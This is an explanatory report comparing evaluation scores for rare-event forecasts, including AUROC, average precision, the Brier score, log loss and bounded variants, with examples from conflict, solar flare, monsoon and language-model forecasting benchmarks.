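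To measure the effect, McDermott and colleagues invented data with two groups, with base rates of 5% and 1% and an overall AUROC of about 0.85. They improved the forecasts step by step in two ways, each on 20 random data sets:

- With 200 cases per group, they corrected one mistake at a time for 50 steps, always choosing one that raised the chosen score the most.
- With 100 cases per group, they shuffled the ranking slightly, kept the best of 15 shuffles, and repeated this 25 times.

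Optimizing for AUROC raised the AUROC within both groups together. Optimizing for average precision improved the high-risk group much more, and in the shuffling experiment the low-risk group got worse. The direction of these results fits the theory, but the low-risk group had only about two events in one experiment and one in the other. It would not be surprising if a score were insensitive to a group with so few events, and the experiments provide little evidence about a group with 50.

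The evidence from real data is mixed. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four data sets, covering income, reoffending, passing the bar exam and death in intensive care, and compared groups by sex and by race in each. They checked whether models with high average precision favored the group with the higher base rate more than models with high AUROC did. They did when the two base rates were far apart, but the results went both ways when the rates were similar. Across the eight comparisons, the effect grew with the ratio of the base rates (rank correlation 0.905).

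Eight points is a small sample, and none of the outcomes was rare. The lowest base rate in any group was 9.3%, and more than three quarters of every group passed the bar exam. The largest ratio between base rates was 2.8, compared with 5 in the invented data. Coup forecasts could involve much larger ratios, so the effect may be stronger there, but these data can't show that. Evaluators worried about this effect can score each group separately, which also avoids the problems of pooling.

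### Which errors cost more

McDermott and colleagues recommend average precision when false alarms are worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when choosing molecules for costly drug tests. They recommend AUROC when misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening, or when nobody knows yet how people will use the forecasts.

They are right that rarity alone doesn't settle the choice. Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) take a similar view in *Metrics Reloaded*, a set of recommendations from a large group of medical imaging experts. They recommend choosing a score based on a description of the whole problem, in which the imbalance between events and non-events is one item among many.

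A and C show how the costs matter. The table lists the two scores and the losses for users with $L = 10$ and $L = 50$.

| Measure | Better forecaster |
|---|---|
| Loss with $L = 10$ | C |
| Loss with $L = 50$ | A |
| Average precision | C |
| AUROC | Tie |

Average precision gives the better forecaster a higher score for the user who needs few false alarms, but not for the user who fears misses. AUROC, which McDermott and colleagues would recommend to the second user, doesn't score A higher either. If the evaluator knows the costs, calculating the loss is better than using either score.

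Their advice for when nobody knows how the forecasts will be used is less convincing. They reason that the score should then treat all corrections equally, because there is no ground for valuing one over another. But evaluators of rare events nearly always know that users will follow up only a small share of the cases, so correcting a mistake near the 5,000th case matters less than correcting one near the 500th. AUROC gives both corrections the same weight. Average precision goes too far the other way, giving a correction near the 100th alarm far more weight than one near the 1,000th, even though a user with $L = 30$ would act on 1,000 of A's cases.

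Average precision can also be very sensitive to luck when there are few events. With 10 events among 1,000 cases, moving the highest-ranked event from second place to first raises average precision by 0.05 and AUROC by only 0.0001. That sensitivity is useful if the first alarm matters that much, but it can also make one lucky ranking look like skill.

Researchers have continued to rely on the rarity argument since 2024. In *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, Billakanti and Shin (2025) use the area under the precision-recall curve and the Brier score as their two main scores, and they choose the first because recessions are rare. They also say that the precision-recall area penalizes false alarms more than AUROC does. That is a good reason to use it if false alarms about recessions are harmful, but it is separate from rarity. They report the chance level, which is 0.086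 because 36 of the 420 months in their test were recession months. Those 36 months came from only four recessions, so neither score is strong evidence of how well the method would forecast a fifth.

### Average precision in conflict forecasting

Conflict forecasters have long used average precision as their main score. The Violence and Impact Early Warning System (VIEWS), a large academic project that forecasts political violence, does so. Von der Maase (2025) does the same in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, comparing VIEWS with HydraNet, a neural network that forecasts violence from past violence alone. Both systems give a monthly probability of deadly violence for each square of land about 55 km wide, up to 36 months ahead. The base rate of deadly violence is about 0.005.

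Von der Maase also reports AUROC and the Brier score. Higher is better for average precision and AUROC, and lower is better for the Brier score. The test covers Africa from 2016 to 2018.

| Type of violence | Score | VIEWS | HydraNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a state | Average precision | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| | AUROC | 0.921 | 0.907 |
| | Brier score | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Between non-state groups | Average precision | 0.047 | 0.134 |
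| | AUROC | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| | Brier score | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Against civilians | Average precision | 0.138 | 0.162 |
| | AUROC | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| | Brier score | 0.003 | 0.007 |

HydraNet has the higher average precision for all three types of violence, but VIEWS has the better AUROC for two of them and the better Brier score for all three. Von der Maase describes HydraNet's performance as state of the art across all tasks, which is true of average precision but not of the other two scores. Even a simple benchmark that assumes no change has a better Brier score than HydraNet for both violence involving a state and violence against civilians.

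HydraNet's design probably explains much of this. Von der Maase tuned it mainly for average precision and trained it with a method that gives extra weight to rare and difficult cases. Such training can improve the top of the ranking while pushing the probabilities too high, an error that average precision does not measure. An agency that can watch only the few riskiest places has reason to prefer HydraNet, but one that compares the stated probability with a cost-based threshold should prefer VIEWS or recalibrate HydraNet first.

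Both systems forecast the same places and months, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Von der Maase also tested a version of HydraNet on data that included the Middle East. Its average precision for violence involving a state was 0.447 instead of 0.304, but the no-change benchmark's score also rose, from 0.13 to 0.28. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from the region rather than from better forecasting. For the same reason, the gap between HydraNet's 0.304 and the 0.270 that *The Currents of Conflict* reports for an earlier method by the same author is weak evidence of improvement, since the earlier method was tested on 2015 to 2017.

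Average precision showed more clearly than AUROC how far ahead the forecasts are useful. For violence involving a state, HydraNet's average precision fell from about 0.6 at the start of the 36-month forecast to below 0.25 at the end, while its AUROC stayed fairly high. The model could still tell dangerous regions from safe ones three years ahead, but its list of the most dangerous places had become much less reliable.

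## The Brier score and other proper scoring rules

Average precision and AUROC depend only on the order of the forecasts, so HydraNet could beat VIEWS on average precision while stating much worse probabilities. The Brier score measures how close each probability was to what happened. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast $x$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event:

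$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecast of 0.20 costs 0.04 if nothing happens and 0.64 if the event happens.

### Why honest forecasts score best

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each combination of forecast and outcome. Dimitriadis and colleagues call the rule proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty.

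The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ but states $x$. The penalty is $(1-x)^2$ with probability $p$ and $x^2$ otherwise, so the expected penalty is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $x$, and $(x-p)^2$ is 0 only when $x = p$, so stating $p$ is the only way to minimize the expected score. A forecaster who believes 20% but says 80% should expect a Brier score 0.36 higher on that case than if they had said 20%.

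The absolute error, $|x-y|$, looks similar but is not proper. Its expected value is $p + (1-2p)x$, which rises with $x$ whenever $p$ is below 0.5, so a forecast of 0 minimizes it for any such event. In the running example, always forecasting 0 gives a mean absolute error of 0.010, lower than A's 0.018.

Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper. An honest forecast never has lower expected accuracy than a dishonest one, but forecasts of 0 and 0.20 get the same score because they fall on the same side of the threshold.

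The Brier score's expected total is a sum with one term per case, and each term depends only on the forecast for that case. The score therefore rewards honest forecasts even when events are linked, unlike AUROC in Byrne's counterexample. A contest that gives a prize only to the winner can still undermine this incentive, because a forecaster who is behind may gain by gambling on extreme forecasts.

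The other common strictly proper score is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 0.20 has a log loss of 0.22 if the event doesn't happen and 1.61 if it does.

### Scores for A, B and C

A's top group of 200 cases has a total squared error of 40 × 0.64 + 160 × 0.04, or 32. The other three groups add 38, 9.9 and 10.0, so A's Brier score is 89.9/10,000, or 0.0090.

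To see whether that is good, an evaluator can compare it with the score for always forecasting the base rate $b$, which is $b(1-b)$, or 0.0099 here. The Brier skill score is the proportional improvement:

$$\text{Brier skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score}}{b(1-b)}$$

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, and one who always predicts the base rate has a skill score of 0. The same calculation works for log loss.

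| Forecaster | Brier score | Brier skill score | Log loss | Log loss skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0090 | 0.09 | 0.0392 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.0181 | −0.83 | 0.0666 | −0.19 |
| C | 0.0074 | 0.25 | 0.0339 | 0.39 |
| Always 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.0560 | 0 |

All three forecasters have an AUROC of 0.901, but they differ on both proper scores. B does worse than a forecaster who always predicts the base rate.

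Dimitriadis and colleagues split the score into three parts to show where such differences come from:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

The Brier score can be split into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty by first recalibrating the forecasts with the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm. Miscalibration is how much recalibration improves the score. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than always forecasting the base rate, and uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate.

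| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0099 | 0.0090 |
| B | 0.0091 | 0.0009 | 0.0099 | 0.0181 |
| C | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0099 | 0.0074 |

A and B differ only in miscalibration, the average squared gap between a model's forecasts and the true rates of its groups. About four fifths of B's miscalibration comes from the 200 cases it forecasts at 0.80. C has no miscalibration and 2.7 times as much discrimination as A. Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest the discrimination component as a replacement for AUROC for measuring discrimination alone.

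Because both parts are in the same units, an evaluator can weigh one against the other. Dimitriadis and colleagues did this for forecasts of falling US output from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a panel of economists. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the panel's average was worse calibrated than one of the members who forecast most often (0.045 against 0.019). But the average discriminated much better (0.104 against 0.053), so its Brier score was better (0.118 against 0.143). The comparison covers only 61 quarters, and output fell in 23% of them.

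### An average over users

The Brier score also has a meaning in terms of decisions. Suppose that a false alarm costs $2c$ and a miss costs $2(1-c)$, so that each costs 1 when $c$ is 0.5. By the cost rule, the user acts when the forecast is above $c$. Now imagine users whose values of $c$ are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a case with forecast $x$ turns out to be a non-event, the users with $c$ below $x$ have raised a false alarm, and the average cost is

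$$\int_0^x 2c\,dc = x^2$$

If the case is an event, the users with $c$ above $x$ have missed it, and the average cost is

$$\int_x^1 2(1-c)\,dc = (1-x)^2$$

These are the two Brier penalties. The Brier score is therefore the average cost over all users, with every threshold weighted equally.

According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, almost every proper scoring rule is an average of this kind, and the rules differ only in their weights. Log loss uses weights proportional to $1/(c(1-c))$, which grow without limit near 0 and 1. As Flores and colleagues explain, this spreads the users evenly over the logarithm of the odds. Users for whom a miss is 1 to 10 times as bad as a false alarm count as much as those for whom it is 10 to 100 times as bad. In the Brier score, the first group has 41% of the weight and the second has 8%. A comes closer to C on log loss because A's advantage is in separating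 cases at 5% from cases at 1%, which matters to the second group.

A Murphy curve plots the loss at each threshold instead of averaging it over all thresholds. The table gives some points on the curves, as total loss over the 10,000 cases.

| Threshold | False alarms as bad as one miss | A | B | C | Always 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.7 | 80 | 240 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | 140 | 180 | 100 | 140 |
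| 0.10 | 9 | 140 | 220 | 100 | 180 |
| 0.03 | 32 | 94 | 134 | 100 | 194 |
| 0.004 | 249 | 35 | 79 | 35 | 79 |
| Average over all thresholds | | 89.9 | 180.9 | 74.1 | 99.0 |

The last row is the area under each curve, which is the Brier score times 10,000. The table also shows that B's skill score of −0.83 understates how useful its forecasts are to some users. At a threshold of 0.03, B's forecasts are much better than the base rate, though A's are better still.

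If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster is at least as good for every user and on every proper score. When the curves cross, as A's and C's do, proper scores can disagree. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that this can happen even between perfectly calibrated forecasters. They also prove that forecasts whose calibration error goes to zero under the Brier score are calibrated under every bounded proper score, so the choice of score matters mainly for comparing discrimination.

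### Tiny numbers for rare events

Critics object that Brier scores for rare events are too small to be informative. Always forecasting 0 in the running example gives 0.0100, which looks nearly perfect and is close to A's 0.0090. In the comparison of conflict forecasts, VIEWS had a Brier score of 0.005 for violence involving a state. If the base rate were 0.005, always forecasting it would also give 0.005, so a reader can't tell from this score alone whether VIEWS has skill.

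Skill scores solve most of this problem. Easy cases also change them much less than they change AUROC. Adding 90,000 safe cases with forecasts of 0 raises A's AUROC from 0.901 to 0.990 but its Brier skill score only from 0.09 to 0.10. Mixed base rates remain a problem. The forecaster who knew only whether each case came from the high-risk or the low-risk group has a skill score of 0.08, almost as high as A's.

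### Thresholds that nobody uses

A more serious objection is that the Brier score gives most of its weight to thresholds that are irrelevant to rare events. Half of the weight goes to thresholds for users who consider a false alarm worse than a miss. Thresholds above 0.20 contribute 64 of A's total of 89.9, although A never raises an alarm at those thresholds.

*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) calls the weights behind the Brier score and log loss "pathological". The researchers object that the Brier score treats every cost ratio as equally plausible, while log loss puts unlimited weight on extreme ratios, where one type of error matters very little compared with the other and a user hardly needs a forecast.

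Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers made a similar argument about medical tests in 2017, which Flores and colleagues re-examine. They preferred net benefit, which counts the hits and subtracts the false alarms after converting them into the same units:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}$$

At a threshold of 0.10, nine false alarms offset one hit. Over the 10,000 cases, A's net benefit is 40 − 160/9, or about 22 hits. C's is 44, and B's is −22, which is worse than never acting. Decision curve analysis plots net benefit against the threshold. At any single threshold, net benefit ranks forecasters in the same order as the Murphy curve.

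Flores and colleagues reproduced the 2017 simulation with a million simulated patients, a fifth of whom were ill. The table shows results for four of the eight tests. Higher is better for net benefit, and lower is better for the two Brier scores.

| Test | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score for thresholds from 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
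| Well calibrated | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Highly specific | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Calls everyone healthy | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

The highly sensitive test has a worse ordinary Brier score than calling everyone healthy, although its net benefit is the highest at a 5% threshold. This is partly because of the test's format. The numbers match a yes-or-no test that catches 95% of ill patients and wrongly flags half of the healthy ones, with each "yes" counted as a forecast of 1. Only about 32% of the patients it flags are ill. If the test stated 0.32 for them and 0.02 for everyone else, its Brier score would be 0.14. The ordinary score correctly penalizes the stated probabilities, but a doctor who knows how to read the test doesn't take them literally.

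The last column is the remedy that Flores and colleagues propose, a Brier score that covers only thresholds between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. The evaluator replaces every forecast below $l$ with $l$ and every forecast above $u$ with $u$, which they call clipping, and then calculates

$$\frac{1}{u-l}\left[\text{Brier score of the clipped forecasts} - \text{Brier score of the clipped outcomes}\right]$$

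For thresholds from 0.01 to 0.03, A's clipped forecasts have a total squared error of 96.60 over the 10,000 cases, and the clipped outcomes have 95.08. Dividing the difference, 1.52, by the width of the range, 0.02, gives the average height of A's Murphy curve there, which is 76. Always forecasting the base rate gives an average height of 196, so A's skill score is 1 − 76/196 = 0.61.

| Thresholds | A's skill | B's skill | C's skill |
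|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.09 | −0.83 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The choice of range matters. For users with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.03, A is the best forecaster and even B is better than the base rate. The bounded score is proper but not strictly proper, so honest forecasting is still a best strategy but not always the only one. If the range starts at 0.01, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.001 can state anything up to 0.01 without penalty.

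Flores and colleagues also tried the method on forecasts of breast cancer. Doctors may offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is above a threshold, but sources put that threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues trained one of four models with a 2% threshold in mind. It had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but the best bounded Brier score and the lowest bounded log loss for thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. This advantage did not show up in AUROC, where it scored 0.591 and the others ranged from 0.574 to 0.606.

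The bounded score is the best answer to this objection for rare events. The evaluator has to choose a range, but a range is much easier to defend than a single threshold. There are other ways to adjust the weights. Schneider and colleagues weight thresholds by how plausible each is for the intended use, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* averages log loss over a plausible range of base rates.

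### Forecasts of zero

Log loss becomes infinite if even one event happens that the forecaster gave a probability of 0. If A rounded its lowest forecast, 0.00125, to 0, its log loss would be infinite because ten events happened in that group, but its Brier score would rise only from 0.008989 to 0.008990.

The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, considered the log loss penalty unacceptable because it gives great weight to small differences between small probabilities. These differences are sometimes very important for rare events. A user for whom a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should act on all of those 8,000 cases if the forecast is 0.00125, and on none of them if it is 0. The Brier score barely differs between the two forecasts. But log loss becomes infinite if an event happens after a forecast of 0, which is also unhelpful because the forecaster's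 other forecasts then have no effect on the score.

A common compromise is to set a probability floor. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a test environment for language-model forecasters, calculates log loss with a floor of 0.001, so the worst penalty is about 6.9. The floor has to be well below the probabilities that matter. A floor of 0.001 is fine for A, but it would hide any difference between risks of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000.

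### Four solar flare forecasters

Dimitriadis and colleagues compared daily forecasts of solar flares of class C or stronger over 577 days in 2016 and 2017. These flares are at least a hundredth as strong as the weakest X-class flares. They happened on 30.3% of the days, so they weren't rare, but the comparison clearly shows what the parts of the score add.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Log loss |
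|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA, United States | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.449 |
| SIDC, Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.515 |
| ASSA, South Korea | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | Infinite |
| MCSTAT, Ireland | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.587 |
| Always the base rate | 0.211 | 0 | 0 | 0.614 |

NOAA is best on every measure. SIDC and MCSTAT have roughly equal ROC curves and nearly the same discrimination, but MCSTAT's miscalibration is more than twice as large. A user who takes the probabilities at face value should therefore prefer SIDC, although the two would differ little in AUROC. After recalibration their Brier scores would be nearly tied, at 0.158 and 0.159, but these figures are optimistic because the recalibration uses the same 577 days.

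ASSA, by contrast, is well calibrated but discriminates poorly, and recalibration can't fix that. Its log loss is infinite because it gave zero probability to at least one outcome that then happened. ASSA has a better Brier score than MCSTAT, but their Murphy curves cross. MCSTAT has the lower loss at thresholds up to about 0.30, so it is the better choice for a satellite operator who fears missing a flare.

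The results for stronger flares, class M and above, show that a good Brier score doesn't guarantee useful probabilities for rare events. Such flares occurred on about 15 of 431 days (3.5%). Of 17 forecasters, the Japanese institute NICT had by far the best Brier score, although it gave only probabilities of 0 and 1. These hard labels had the lowest loss at most thresholds, but NICT's log loss was infinite. Most of the 17 had a worse log loss than a forecast of the base rate. With only 15 events, NICT's lead could be partly luck.

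### Matching the score to the decision

Flores and colleagues match each common score to the kind of decision it fits, based on whether the user decides about each case separately or can act on only a fixed number of cases, and on how much the evaluator knows in advance.

| | Separate decision for each case | Fixed number of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or number not known in advance | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, average precision |
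| Threshold or number known | Net benefit, or accuracy if both errors are equally bad | Precision or recall at that number |

In this scheme, AUROC suits a hospital with a limited but varying number of beds, while the Brier score and log loss suit a published coup forecast that many people use for unrelated decisions. Schneider and colleagues support this division by proving that neither proper score matches the goal of picking the most events in a list of limited length, whatever weights the evaluator gives to different lengths, because both scores also depend on forecasts that never affect which cases make the list.

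In the survey of 2,610 papers from 2024, proper scores appeared in fewer than 15% of the papers overall and fewer than 5% at ICML, a large machine learning conference. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the ICML papers with yes-or-no classifiers and 61.3% of those at FAccT, a conference on fairness. At the health conference CHIL, 78.8% reported AUROC and 27.7% average precision.

Flores and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly use scores that don't fit how people will use their models. Their survey is good evidence of which scores papers report, since spot checks confirmed the counts for accuracy and AUROC. It is weaker evidence that those scores don't fit the models' use. A language model judged that nearly all of the papers involved separate decisions, but Flores and colleagues left that result out of their summary because the judgment required more complex reasoning.

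### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, report AUROC and proper scores together. Their system forecasts the probability that the monsoon rains will start in each of the next four weeks, for areas of 2° by 2°. An Indian government program sent the forecasts to 38 million farmers in 2025. A farmer with irrigation can risk planting early, but one whose family depends on the crop may not be able to, so the forecasters could not choose one threshold for everyone.

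Besides AUROC and the Brier score, they used the ranked probability score, which also accounts for how far off in time a forecast was. It adds up the forecast probabilities week by week, squares the gap between each running total and the outcome (0 before the rains start, 1 from that week on), and sums the squares. If the rains start in week 3, a forecaster who was certain of week 2 gets a penalty of 1 and one who was certain of week 1 gets 2, whereas the Brier score penalizes both equally.

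The final system blends two AI weather models with a statistical model based on past start dates. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, it improved on the historical average by 5–10% on the Brier score, 20–25% on the ranked probability score and 3–5 percentage points on AUROC.

The study also shows that how much a skill score means depends on its reference forecast. In late June, the historical average can imply that the rains have probably started, even though a farmer can see that they haven't. In one region, if the rains had not come by June 26, the historical average gave a 9% chance that they would start in the following week. A version updated for the dry weather so far gave 42%. One week ahead, the blended system's Brier score was about 25% better than the historical average but only about 15% better than the updated version, which is closer to what farmers already know. For coup forecasts,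 a comparable reference would use each country's recent history as well as the global base rate.

### Benchmarks for language-model forecasters

Proper scores are also the usual choice for testing language models as forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* calls the Brier score standard in this field. The best-known test is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, which Epoch AI describes as a benchmark where models estimate the probabilities of future events. Some questions come from prediction markets, and software generates others from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and the economy.

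ForecastBench ranked systems by a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of each question until March 2026, when the institute converted it to a "Brier Index". *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* gives the formula, before the adjustment for difficulty:

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{mean Brier score}}\right)$$

On the index, always answering 0.5 scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) explains that converting Brier scores to the index doesn't affect the rankings, because the index always rises when the Brier score falls.

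The index is easier to read for questions with nearly even odds but misleading for rare events. In the running example, always forecasting the base rate scores 90.1, while A scores 90.5 and C scores 91.4. The index isn't proper for a single question, where it equals 100 minus 100 times the absolute error. This hardly matters over hundreds of questions, because chance has little effect on the mean Brier score.

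Scores on ForecastBench have changed quickly. An earlier update, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reports a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, against 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026 the institute had announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the benchmark, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cautions that the questions with known outcomes are mostly the short-term and database ones. In a separate contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap had been 20 points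 in the second quarter of 2025.

Other benchmarks differ in how much they test the probabilities. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, say that Prophet Arena, which also uses questions about future events, emphasizes calibration. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) rates Prophet Arena as testing calibration fully, ForecastBench partly and FutureX not at all. FutureX uses accuracy for questions with one right answer and F1 for those with several (*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, 2025).

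AUROC would be a poor main score for these benchmarks. The questions have little in common, so ranking an election upset against a rise in the oil price means little. People who read a forecast want the probability itself, but AUROC scores only the ranking. Many questions also have several possible answers or ask for a quantity, and Brier-type scores extend easily to both. *ForecastBench-Sim* uses one of these, the continuous ranked probability score, for quantities.

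A proper score also gives each question its own penalty, which AUROC can't do. ForecastBench relies on these penalties to adjust for difficulty when systems answer different questions. Lu (2025) warns in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable, because the sets can differ in difficulty. For example, always forecasting the base rate scores 0.25 if half of the events happen and 0.0475 if 5% do.

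A good average score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a model forecasts rare events well. Giving a 1% chance to an event whose true probability is 5% understates the risk fivefold but adds only 0.0016 to the expected penalty. Forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.01, more than six times as much.
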